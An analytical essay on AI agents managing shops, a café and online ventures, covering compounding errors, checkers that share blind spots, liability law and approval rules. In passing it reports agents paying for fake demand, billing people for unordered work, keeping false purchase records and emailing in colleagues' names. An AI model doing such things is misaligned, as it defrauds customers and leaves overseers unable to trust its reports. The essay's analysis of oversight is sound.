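The profits correspond most closely to whether a business had customers available at the start. The fridge stood in an office full of people who passed it every day, and no report mentions it paying rent. Physical work does not fit the pattern of profits, since the online businesses involved no physical work and all lost money. Hostile customers do not fit it either, since they were most common in the business that did best.

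Four cases are too few to separate eight possible explanations, though, and Andon Labs was involved in all four. The rescues also distort the comparison, because people helped the vending shop towards its profit while the online agents had to manage alone. Skyfall AI's three purchased businesses would be a useful addition, but the company has not published their profits or how often their owner stepped in. Looking at how each feature could cause trouble, and whether it did, is more informative.

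### How each feature causes trouble

Each extra kind of decision brings its own rules and facts, and it can also conflict with the others. Buying eggs, for example, makes sense for most cafés but not for one without a stove. The vending shop's agent makes five kinds of decision, which form ten pairs. The café's agent, Mona, makes only two more kinds, but seven kinds form 21 pairs, so the café has about twice as many possible conflicts.

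Requests that arrive together share the limited space in the model's context window, and the agent can mix up their details. That may be why Vendo, the agent that bought items for Fortune's conference, lost track of its orders.

Slow results make it harder to learn. A manager who sees the effect of a price within a day can try 30 prices in a month, but if a change in hiring takes three months to show its effect, the manager can try only four a year. By the time the effect appears, the original decision may also have dropped out of the agent's context window. And some slow problems never produce a message for the agent to answer. For example, nobody emailed Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, to report that an employee had been late for the tenth time. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, pointed out that agents have difficulty acting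 without direct prompts.

Physical work makes a business harder for an agent to run because the agent knows only what people tell it or cameras show it. In photos of the San Francisco shop floor, Luna kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the floor unattended. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, he said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

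Legal duties are difficult because the agent first has to recognise that a question involves the law. The agents in Anthropic's office failed to do this with the onion contract. A legal mistake is also harder to undo than a bad price.

An agent's average reliability is a poor guide to how well it will withstand hostile customers, because they keep trying until something works. If each attempt to trick an agent has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Customers can then repeat the trick that worked. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars from the vending shop below market value, which they could have resold at a profit. A supermarket has far more customers than an office fridge, so it may face more attempts even if only a tiny fraction of them are hostile.

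### How errors compound, and when they don't

Suppose a business depends on n decisions, each with probability q of going right, and a mistake in one does not affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that the first two both go right is q × q, and the chance that all n go right is qⁿ.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each decision right, independently of the others, it will get ten decisions all right about 90% of the time, but 500 all right only about 0.7% of the time. An agent that made 20 decisions a day would reach 500 in 25 days.

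This assumes that nobody repairs anything. If a checker catches and repairs a share c of the mistakes in time, each decision ends badly with probability (1 − q)(1 − c), and the chance that all n end well is:

[1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If an agent gets one decision in 100 wrong and a checker catches 95% of its mistakes, only one decision in 2,000 ends badly, and 500 decisions all end well about 78% of the time. Without the checker, the agent would have to make one-twentieth as many mistakes to do as well. This is one reason a simple required check on prices could help Anthropic's shop so much.

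Even the improved formula can be badly misleading, because it treats every unrepaired mistake as fatal, and most are not. A café that buys too many napkins can open as usual the next day. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions, and only one mistake in 100 could close the business, then the business would survive 500 decisions with no checker about 95% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰).

The costs of harmless mistakes add up instead of multiplying. If the agent gets each decision right with probability q = 0.99, it makes five mistakes on average in 500 decisions, and if each costs $10, the business loses $50. Mona's duplicate orders were mistakes of this kind.

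The important numbers are how many decisions could seriously damage the business and how often the agent gets those right. Nobody has measured either number for any of the real businesses. Dangerous decisions can also be hard to recognize in advance. In the first Vending-Bench simulation, some businesses collapsed after the agent looked for a delivery a few hours too early.

The formula's other doubtful assumption is that mistakes are independent. A false entry in an agent's records can cause a series of further mistakes, so the real risk may be higher than the formula gives. The risk may also be lower, because mistakes can cluster in particular tasks and leave the others nearly free of them, as GPT-6 Sol's mistakes tended to do in the BizAgentBench payment tests.

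### Checkers with the same blind spots

A checker can catch 95% of mistakes only if it notices what the first agent missed. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions and three reviewers each miss 20% of its mistakes. If the reviewers are independent, all three miss a given mistake only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and the chance of making 500 decisions without an uncaught mistake is about 96%. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same mistakes, the group still misses 20%, and the chance falls to about 37%.

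Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

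Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, so a firm could catch more errors by using a different company's model as the reviewer. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Although better models make fewer mistakes, those mistakes may be harder for another model to catch. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading others gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same answer.

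Having several models vote on an answer does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so voting often missed a correct answer that was available. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

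The percentages from both studies may not carry over to a shop. They come from exam questions, whose wrong options may be designed to look attractive, and most business decisions do not come with four answers to choose from. Still, the same problem appeared in Anthropic's office, where the CEO agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved most of the shopkeeper's requests for leniency. Checks against suppliers' prices, which do not depend on the model's judgment, worked better there.

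### One weak step

Kremer's O-ring theory describes businesses in which mistakes multiply. Its name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave each task a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives when a worker does that task. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is:

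n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here B is the output per worker if everyone does their task perfectly. A q of 0.95 can mean that a worker ruins one product in 20, or that every product loses 5% of its value. So a mistake doesn't have to ruin the product, but the losses from each task still multiply.

Suppose a business has ten tasks, and an agent performs nine at a quality of 0.99 and the tenth at 0.5. The business keeps about 46% of its potential value. Perfecting the nine good tasks would raise this only to 50%, while improving the tenth to 0.99 would raise it to about 90%. A model that improves at everything except its weakest task may therefore hardly improve the business.

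Kremer points out that companies can fail because of bad marketing even if their design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent. Something close to this happened to most of the online businesses, whose agents could build a product but not find buyers. In his theory, extra workers cannot make up for a lack of skill, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A company therefore cannot fix poor marketing by running more copies of the agent that is bad at it.

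Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can spot a defective product and stop working on it. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure, and if the result was good enough, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The best workers do the last stages because mistakes there destroy the most work. An agent's errors, even at the same rate, therefore do more damage near the end of a process. A mistake in a contract wastes a few minutes if someone catches it in the draft, but may bind the company for years once the contract is signed.

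Kremer's model overstates how much the parts of some businesses depend on each other. If one slot of a vending machine holds a snack nobody wants, the other slots still sell, so the losses add up instead of multiplying. A café fits the model better, since good bread is worth little if nobody has ordered a filling or the barista has the day off. This difference probably explains more of the café's difficulty than the number of decisions does.

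### What the theory implies for automation

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same idea to workers who hand some of their tasks to machines. A worker's time is fixed, so automating one task leaves more time for the others, which can improve their quality. If a café owner spends an hour a day on each of ten tasks and an agent takes over eight, the owner can spend five hours on each of the other two.

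Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore a poor way to predict how many people it will replace, because it ignores the bottlenecks, which become more valuable as everything around them improves. The office vending shop fits this pattern fairly well. The agent dealt with orders and customers, which left people free to work on the procedures holding the business back. At the café, Andon left a wider range of work to the agent, including some it did badly.

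In the same model, Gans and Goldfarb find that businesses may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if the machines improve smoothly. For years, a company might gain little from handing over its last few management tasks, and then find it worthwhile to hand over all of them at once. So failures in 2026 do not imply that progress towards AI-run companies will be gradual.

The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that depend on one another, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Letting AI do a step in the middle of a chain can then be cheapest even if people do that step better, presumably because each transfer to a person and back takes time and risks misunderstanding.

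The order of software and physical steps affects how often work passes between an agent and people. In a business with four of each, the work is handed over once if all the software steps come first, and seven times if the steps alternate. A vending shop is nearer to the first arrangement, since an agent can find a product, compare prices, order it and record the purchase before any physical work starts. In a café, the agent needs to know what the baristas used today before it can order for tomorrow. Demirer and colleagues found that, in existing automation, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with their model.

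### Why companies keep the awkward work

A company could in principle buy every task from an outside supplier. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using a market has costs. Someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. In a long arrangement, the buyer often cannot say in advance exactly what they will want. Under an employment contract, the employee agrees to follow directions within set limits, so the employer can decide the details later.

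If Coase is right, companies tend to keep more of the work whose details somebody has to settle along the way, because they can easily buy tasks they can describe in advance, such as restocking a machine for a fee. The work inside a company is therefore not a typical sample of all work.

Agents do better when somebody has already settled the details of a task, as was the case for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in BizAgentBench. High scores on freelance projects with a complete brief may therefore overstate how well an agent would do the work companies keep for their own staff.

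Coase also explained why one giant firm does not do everything. As a firm grows, its manager makes more mistakes, especially if its transactions are spread over many places, differ from one another or involve prices that change often. Expanding to twenty vending machines mainly spreads the transactions over more places, while running a café makes them more varied. If an agent's mistakes increase quickly with variety, Coase's argument suggests it should run a small, uniform business, which roughly matches Petersson's ranking of businesses.

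Agents could move that limit in either direction, since they can cheaply write instructions to staff and negotiate with suppliers. Coase expected inventions such as the telephone to make firms larger by reducing the cost of managing people far away, but he added that an invention could make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets even more. In that case, a group of small agent-run firms that trade with one another might replace a large company, but only if contracts could cover the work that companies now arrange internally.

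### What a vending machine tests

Skills in buying, pricing, correspondence and record-keeping carry over directly from the vending shop to larger businesses, and Luna and Mona used all four. Correspondence carried over best, as Mona showed by getting permits and opening supplier accounts. Buying and record-keeping carried over less well. Luna's prices are hard to judge because the shop had so few customers.

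The weaknesses carried over too. The vending agent bought too many tungsten cubes, Luna bought too many candles and Mona too many gloves. The vending agent gave customers discounts they didn't need, and Luna let a worker arrive late week after week. Both forgot policies they had made themselves. An experienced observer of the vending business could have predicted most of these problems, but its profits would have been a poor predictor of how the shop and the café performed.

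Several parts of running a company never came up at the fridge:

- **Managing people.** Andon's staff restocked the shelves, and Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, did not have to deal with their lateness, holidays or disagreements.
- **Strategy.** Claudius could change its range, but it never had to decide whether the company should be in a different business. Backlund said of Luna that it could do each task individually but might lack something "more strategic".
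- **Liability.** Anthropic and Andon stood behind the shop, and an unwise snack order could not bankrupt either of them.
- **Departments that depend on one another.** Nobody in sales could promise a customer something that the engineers then had to build.
- **Finding customers.** The office supplied them, and they were curious about the shop from the beginning.

The last item, a steady supply of customers, may be the most important for a new business. It is also the easiest to overlook when extrapolating from the vending machine, because a fridge's lack of employees is obvious, while its customers are easy to take for granted. In September the San Francisco shop's revenue was far below its token cost despite a good location for passing trade, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quoted. Tuutti reported that token costs at the Stockholm café matched or exceeded sales on many days.

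### Could a large company be many simple ones?

A defender of the analogy can reply that large companies divide their work into small jobs. A supermarket chain has spent decades defining these jobs and writing procedures for them, so that one person orders dairy products, another approves invoices, and an auditor checks both. If an agent can run a vending machine, a company might give each agent a job of about that size and rely on its existing structure to manage the complexity.

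Some of the evidence supports this reply. Anthropic thought its merchandise agent succeeded partly because it had a clearly separate role, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drinks. In the AutoVend simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol ran 20 vending machines and earned more than a program with fixed rules. A large firm also has things the café lacked, such as years of sales records, regular customers and enough money to survive a bad month.

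But the parts of the work still depend on each other after it is divided. When Skyfall's growth and engineering agents passed a website update back and forth, the update didn't happen, even though each agent had a clear role. Hospital programs that teams of agents wrote in separate parts missed more sick patients than those written by a single agent, because the teams were less likely to test the whole program. Written procedures and making one agent responsible helped in several of these experiments, so better design can reduce the problem. However, people did most of that design work, after seeing what went wrong.

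Andon's shop and café already divide work this way. Lichtenberg describes a lead agent that acts as a mechanical CEO, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Both businesses still lost money and made basic ordering mistakes. This is weak evidence against the reply, since a lack of customers and high token costs would have hurt a well-organised business too, but it suggests that giving agents departmental roles is not enough alone.

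Existing firms also rely on checks that would weaken if agents took every role. An auditor is useful partly because they have different training from the person who placed the order, and their own reasons to report a problem. If copies of one model place the order, approve the invoice and audit the accounts, the checks may catch far fewer mistakes. A company could keep the checks partly independent by using different models, ordinary software and people.

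The online businesses are the strongest evidence that complexity alone does not make a business hard for an agent. They had no premises, no staff and few legal duties, yet none of the 15 in Andon's trial or the seven in Bottleneck's follow-up made money. Their agents had to work out what strangers would pay for and how to reach them, and an agent cannot learn which product to sell just by dividing that problem into smaller tasks.

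These losses are stronger evidence that agents can't start companies than that they can't run established ones. The trials lasted only about three days, and a large retailer already knows what its customers buy. An agent that took it over could rely on that knowledge for months before a poor strategy showed up in the accounts. A few months of steady sales there would therefore be weak evidence that the agent could cope when customers began to want something else.

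## The arguments over handing over a whole company, and where delegation can extend

An agent can be worth using even if it manages less well than a person. If a manager costs a company $250 a day and an agent costs $50, the agent can make $200 worth of extra mistakes a day before the owner is worse off. At the Stockholm café, Mona wasted $106 on delivery fees in two days, well within that allowance. Cost is probably the best argument for handing over a whole company, because it does not depend on forecasts about future models. But the argument holds only when mistakes are small and regular, and one large mistake can wipe out a year's savings.

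### The case for a handover

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. The extra hours are worth more to a business with customers in many time zones than to a café with fewer than ten purchases a day.

The most ambitious argument is that AI workers can be copied. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined companies in a future where AI can do almost anything a person can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, review every code change and answer every customer. The copies would pass what they learned to a central "mega-Sundar". A company could also copy a whole team that works well and put the copies on a thousand projects. Human firms cannot reproduce themselves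 this way, so Patel expects AI firms to evolve much faster.

Patel was only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay assumes the hardest part, an AI manager worth copying. Copying Luna, which stocked too many candles, would have repeated that mistake in every shop. Patel also expects a firm of copies to have no principal-agent problem, which arises when employees pursue their own aims or misjudge what matters to the company. But Claudius and its CEO got in each other's way even though they ran on the same model. Patel concedes that the problem would get worse between the AI and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing" by comparison.

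The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could change who should make decisions, by recording know-how that only people on the spot used to have and by processing much more information. That would often favour moving decisions to the centre of a company. But somebody has to record the know-how first. Mona, for example, did not know that the kitchen in Stockholm had no stove, although the baristas did.

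Companies may also feel that they have to act quickly. Amjad Masad is the chief executive of Replit, which sells tools for building software with agents. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad (2026) predicted that every Fortune 500 company will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030, and that their competitors will have to change or fall behind. By his definition, though, people still set the goals and remain accountable, and agents ask for approval at set boundaries. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson, who warned of AI-first companies undercutting established ones, also expects companies to keep their top executives, although a future chief operating officer may not have "that many colleagues". Neither forecast amounts to full autonomy. Even *Looking back from 2041*, a speculative scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the first companies without human workers as mostly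 gimmicks. The companies that spread in that scenario have a human board and almost no human managers below it.

### How well the objections hold up

One objection to handing an agent a whole company is that nearly all the trials lost money. Supporters can answer that agents are improving quickly, as they have on freelance projects, and that failed attempts cost little. Claude Fable 5.2's online businesses lost an average of $203 each, so an investor could finance 100 of them for about $20,300 plus token costs, and one lasting success might repay all of it. The 22 failures in the Andon and Bottleneck trials are consistent with a success rate of one in 100, which would produce 22 failures in a row about 80% of the time (0.99²² ≈ 0.80).

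This reply leaves out the burden on everyone else. Bottleneck's seven agents sent about 400 emails each, so 100 businesses run the same way would send about 40,000. Andon's rule against contacting strangers avoids that, but an investor who wants as many attempts as possible has little reason to adopt it.

Critics also point to hidden human labour, such as the people at Andon who noticed that an employee in San Francisco was usually late. Human executives rely on lawyers, accountants and assistants too, so it is reasonable for an agent to have some help, but the cost of that help must be counted. If a $50-a-day agent needs two hours of help from someone who earns $60 an hour, it costs $170 a day, and its saving over the $250 manager falls from $200 a day to $80.

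Dishonesty is a harder objection to answer. Agents under pressure to make money have paid for fake demand and billed people for work they had not ordered. Some models are much more honest than others, so an owner can choose an honest one. But if owners copy whichever firms earn the most, as Patel expects, they will also copy any dishonesty that customers and regulators fail to catch.

Copying can also cause many failures at once. Suppose a forged letter would fool 2% of human shop managers. Among 1,000 different managers, about 20 would fall for it. If copies of one agent ran all 1,000 shops, the letter might fool almost none or almost all of them. An insurer can cope with 20 failures much more easily than with 1,000 on the same day. But the owner could correct every copy after the first failure, much faster than retraining 1,000 people. Whether copying makes the shops safer depends on whether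 the correction reaches the other copies before the letter does.

The objection about jobs gets stronger as agents improve. One reader replied to Patel that when a company replaces an engineer, it also removes a customer from the rest of the economy. Masad reports that Replit's staff feel as if they are "being promoted", but Replit sells the product, and its employees may not be typical. An owner deciding whether to use an agent doesn't have to consider what the workers lose, so this is mainly a question for governments. According to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, the state will require employers to say when an AI system has caused a mass layoff.

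### Who answers for an agent's contracts and dismissals

US law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person or company that uses it. When Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers, Andon had to pay for them, whether or not anyone had expected the order. The employee Luna wanted to dismiss would have had to bring any claim against Andon, the legal employer.

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the law bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and that no other US state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used. The rules take effect on July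 1, 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

Andon's dismissal in August would probably have met the main requirement, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation and could check it against the attendance record. The act would restrict Luna more in smaller matters. A formal written warning is presumably a disciplinary decision, so Luna could not issue one alone, even when its own handbook called for one.

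The law is stricter about directors than about managers. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company to have at least one director and each director to be "a natural person". The statute gives no reason, but directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue them. An agent has no money of its own to pay damages and no career to be banned from.

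Delaware's section on officers, such as the chief executive, does not require them to be natural persons. Nevada does, according to an article on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, while California's wording is open to interpretation. A Delaware company could therefore try to run itself with one human director and an AI in every management role. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines this protection in relation to algorithms. The human director would be taking a risk, because an AI agent is not legally a person and it is uncertain whether its reports count.

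In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that the requirement for directors to be natural persons is outdated and that companies should be free to appoint AI directors, which could help in ways that people cannot. An agent could read far more of a company's documents than a director who attends a few meetings a year. But a board can already get that benefit by asking an agent for advice. Giving the agent a vote adds little, and nobody can be sued for its decision.

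### A company with no human members

Limited liability companies (LLCs) have much looser rules. The owners of an LLC, called members, write an operating agreement that can arrange control of the company almost however they like. The law professor Shawn Bayern first described in *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) how software might end up in charge of one. One of Bayern's examples was software that manages a network of vending machines. The method has four steps:

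1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement gives legal force to the software's decisions.
3. The agreement also overrides the usual rule that an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members.
4. The person gives up membership, and the LLC continues under the software's control.

The 90-day rule comes from a model law that more than 20 states have used. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that the rule is only a default and points out that New York's statute explicitly lets an operating agreement set a different period. Lawyers tend to object that a court would call the result absurd. Bayern replies that it is unclear who could bring the case. Someone who sold a house to such an LLC, for example, could hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money. A court would also struggle to distinguish this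 LLC from one with a single human member who always does what the software recommends.

In practice, an owner who wants an agent to run a business can stay on as the member and never interfere. The law therefore does little to prevent an agent from running a small company with full autonomy, as long as someone is willing to be responsible for it.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) worries about removing that person. LoPucki expects companies controlled by algorithms to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies. A legal identity would let an algorithm trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is an algorithm, and the company could move quickly to a more lenient legal system.

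Agents that can barely sell a dozen items are unlikely to build criminal empires soon. Still, the unsolicited invoices in Bottleneck's follow-up give the warning some support, because a careless recipient might have paid. Bottleneck could cancel the invoices, but in an LLC without members, nobody would have had the authority to cancel them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs but owned by people. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and the law could trace its agents' actions back to its human owners. That would deal with the problem of the missing owner, but if the owner puts very little money into an A-corp, the people it harms might still have nothing to collect.

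### Bills that would keep AI out of company office

Some state legislators want to rule out such arrangements. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. AI systems could not own property either. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm an AI causes, even if they called it "aligned". Courts could also hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

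The bill has made little progress. In April 2026, the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page still listed it as before the Technology and Innovation Committee. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI rules by their December deadline. A Missouri House bill contains the same ban on AI officers and managers. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that a Missouri senator's bill against AI personhood stalled when two colleagues worried that the state could lose almost $90 million in federal broadband money.

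Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee may have a law too. The Regulatory Review listed its bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) says the governor had signed it. Denying an agent personhood does not stop a company from letting it make decisions. Ohio's ban on AI managers applies more directly to shops like Luna's, but a company could probably get around much of it by naming an employee as manager and calling the agent a tool.

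### A rule for each decision

Whether to hand over a whole company is too broad a question for most owners. They can decide separately for each kind of decision, by comparing what mistakes would cost with what it costs to have a person check. The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. A review is worth paying for if:

share of errors the reviewer catches × expected loss > cost of the review

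Here are two invented examples.

| | 200 small reorders a month | One $50,000 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% each | 1% |
| Loss from an error | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $40 a month | $500 |
| Cost of review | $1,000 a month, at $5 each | $50 |

The company should let the agent place the reorders without review, because even a perfect reviewer would cost 25 times as much as the mistakes. Checking every reorder would pay only if the agent got more than a quarter of them wrong, or if each error cost more than $500. The contract should be reviewed, since even a reviewer who catches only one bad contract in ten saves $50 on average, which covers the fee.

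The loss also depends on how quickly somebody notices the error and whether they can undo it. If an agent sets a price $1 too low on a product that sells 50 a day, the company loses $50 by the next morning but $1,500 if nobody notices for a month. A daily report on unusual prices may therefore save more money than having a person approve every price. The company can't correct a signed contract the next day as it can a price.

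Expected losses can mislead when a single mistake could close the business. A company that signs 20 contracts a year, each with a 1% chance of ruining it, has an 18% chance of ruin within the year. It should have a person check those contracts even if the average loss looks acceptable. The calculation should also include losses to other people. Mona's emails in colleagues' names cost the café almost nothing, so an owner who counted only money would have allowed them.

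Nobody has measured the error rates for most of this work, so any use of the rule starts with guesses. For common tasks, the rule seems to favour these arrangements:

| Work | What an error does | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Wastes a little money on a reorder, much more on a long contract | The agent for routine orders; a person for new suppliers and long contracts |
| Pricing | Loses some margin, usually for a day or two | The agent, between a minimum and a maximum |
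| Customer service | Costs one refund, unless customers learn to repeat a trick | The agent, up to a limit for each customer and each day |
| Hiring and dismissal | Can cost someone their living, and may take months to show | A person, using records the agent has gathered |
| Regulated filings | Can bring a fine or the loss of a licence | A named person, who checks the agent's draft |
| Strategy | Can waste years or sink the company | The owners, with the agent's analysis |

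Filings vary more than the table suggests. Mona's rejected sketch only delayed the café, but a false tax return might go unnoticed for years, and the person who signed it would be responsible. Strategic decisions also vary, because a company can try some ideas cheaply. An agent could safely decide to test a new product in one shop, while the owners decide whether to sell it in all of them.

### Spending caps and approval gates

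A spending cap limits the damage without anyone having to judge whether a purchase is sensible. It works best as a limit on total spending. Mona's repeated orders to one supplier were a problem only together, so a cap on each order might have let them all through, but a daily cap for each supplier would have stopped them.

Spending caps fail when an action costs nothing at first. The onion contract at Anthropic's office required no immediate payment, but the shop's possible loss had no upper limit. An uninvited invoice looks like income. A company therefore needs approval rules based on the kind of action as well as the amount. It could require approval for any message to an authority, any first contract with a new partner and any kind of deal the business has not made before. Skyfall's rules for Steve similarly combine cost and type of decision.

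Ordinary software should apply these rules wherever possible. If the agent decides which actions are unusual enough to need approval, it will fail to flag those whose importance it doesn't recognise, which most need a person's review.

### Can people review so many decisions?

Andon's slogan on Y Combinator is that safety from humans in the loop is "a mirage", and a simple calculation gives it some support. If a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute on each, the review takes almost 17 hours, more than two working days. A faster reviewer will miss more, especially after approving hundreds of good decisions in a row. The reviewer may also see only the agent's own account. Someone who checked Vendo's purchase records, which were false, would have found everything in order.

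Yet people did catch the email to MIT, the onion contract and the doubtful hire in San Francisco. Masad offers evidence from a busier setting. By the middle of 2026, he says, Replit's engineers were producing almost three times as much code as at the start of the year, with no rise in review times, reversed changes or incidents. These are a vendor's figures, and code is unusually easy to check because engineers can run automated tests. If "review times" means the time per change, total review work may have grown a great deal.

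Both sides can be right about different decisions. A person who approves 1,000 routine actions a day will probably catch little, but the same person could review ten properly. The evidence they review also matters. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 947 required a reviewer to investigate independently, using evidence such as personnel files, examples of the worker's output and interviews with witnesses. That would take hours, which is reasonable for a dismissal but not for an order of napkins. For napkin orders, a company can check a small random sample each month. Checking the sample costs more than the errors it finds, but it shows whether the error rate is still near 1%.

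### The shadow copy

Petersson's proposal to run an AI "side by side" with the real company could supply the missing error rates. The agent would receive the same emails, sales figures and stock lists as the managers and record what it would do, without acting. The company would then compare its decisions with theirs. Customers would face no risk, and the test would use the company's own problems instead of a simulator's.

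The comparison gets harder after the first disagreement. If the agent would have ordered 50 loaves and the manager ordered 30, the next day's stock reflects the manager's choice. The company can give the agent the real stock figures every morning, but that tests separate decisions, not whether the agent can cope with the consequences of its own mistakes over a year. Or it can simulate what would have happened with 50 loaves, but then the weaknesses of simulation return. A shadow copy also can't show how customers would have reacted to a price they never saw, or whether they would have tricked the agent. And a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the agent was wrong, because the manager may have been.

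A shadow copy is most useful for frequent decisions whose results appear quickly. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 decisions in a row without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That takes six weeks at 200 reorders a month, but 15 years at 20 large contracts a year.

Even that would not be enough to drop the review of a $50,000 contract. A review that costs $50 is worthwhile unless the chance of total loss is below 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,000 contracts without a failure. The company could speed this up by testing the agent on old contracts with known outcomes, much as Andon replayed the dismissal with other models, but few companies have 3,000 comparable contracts on file.
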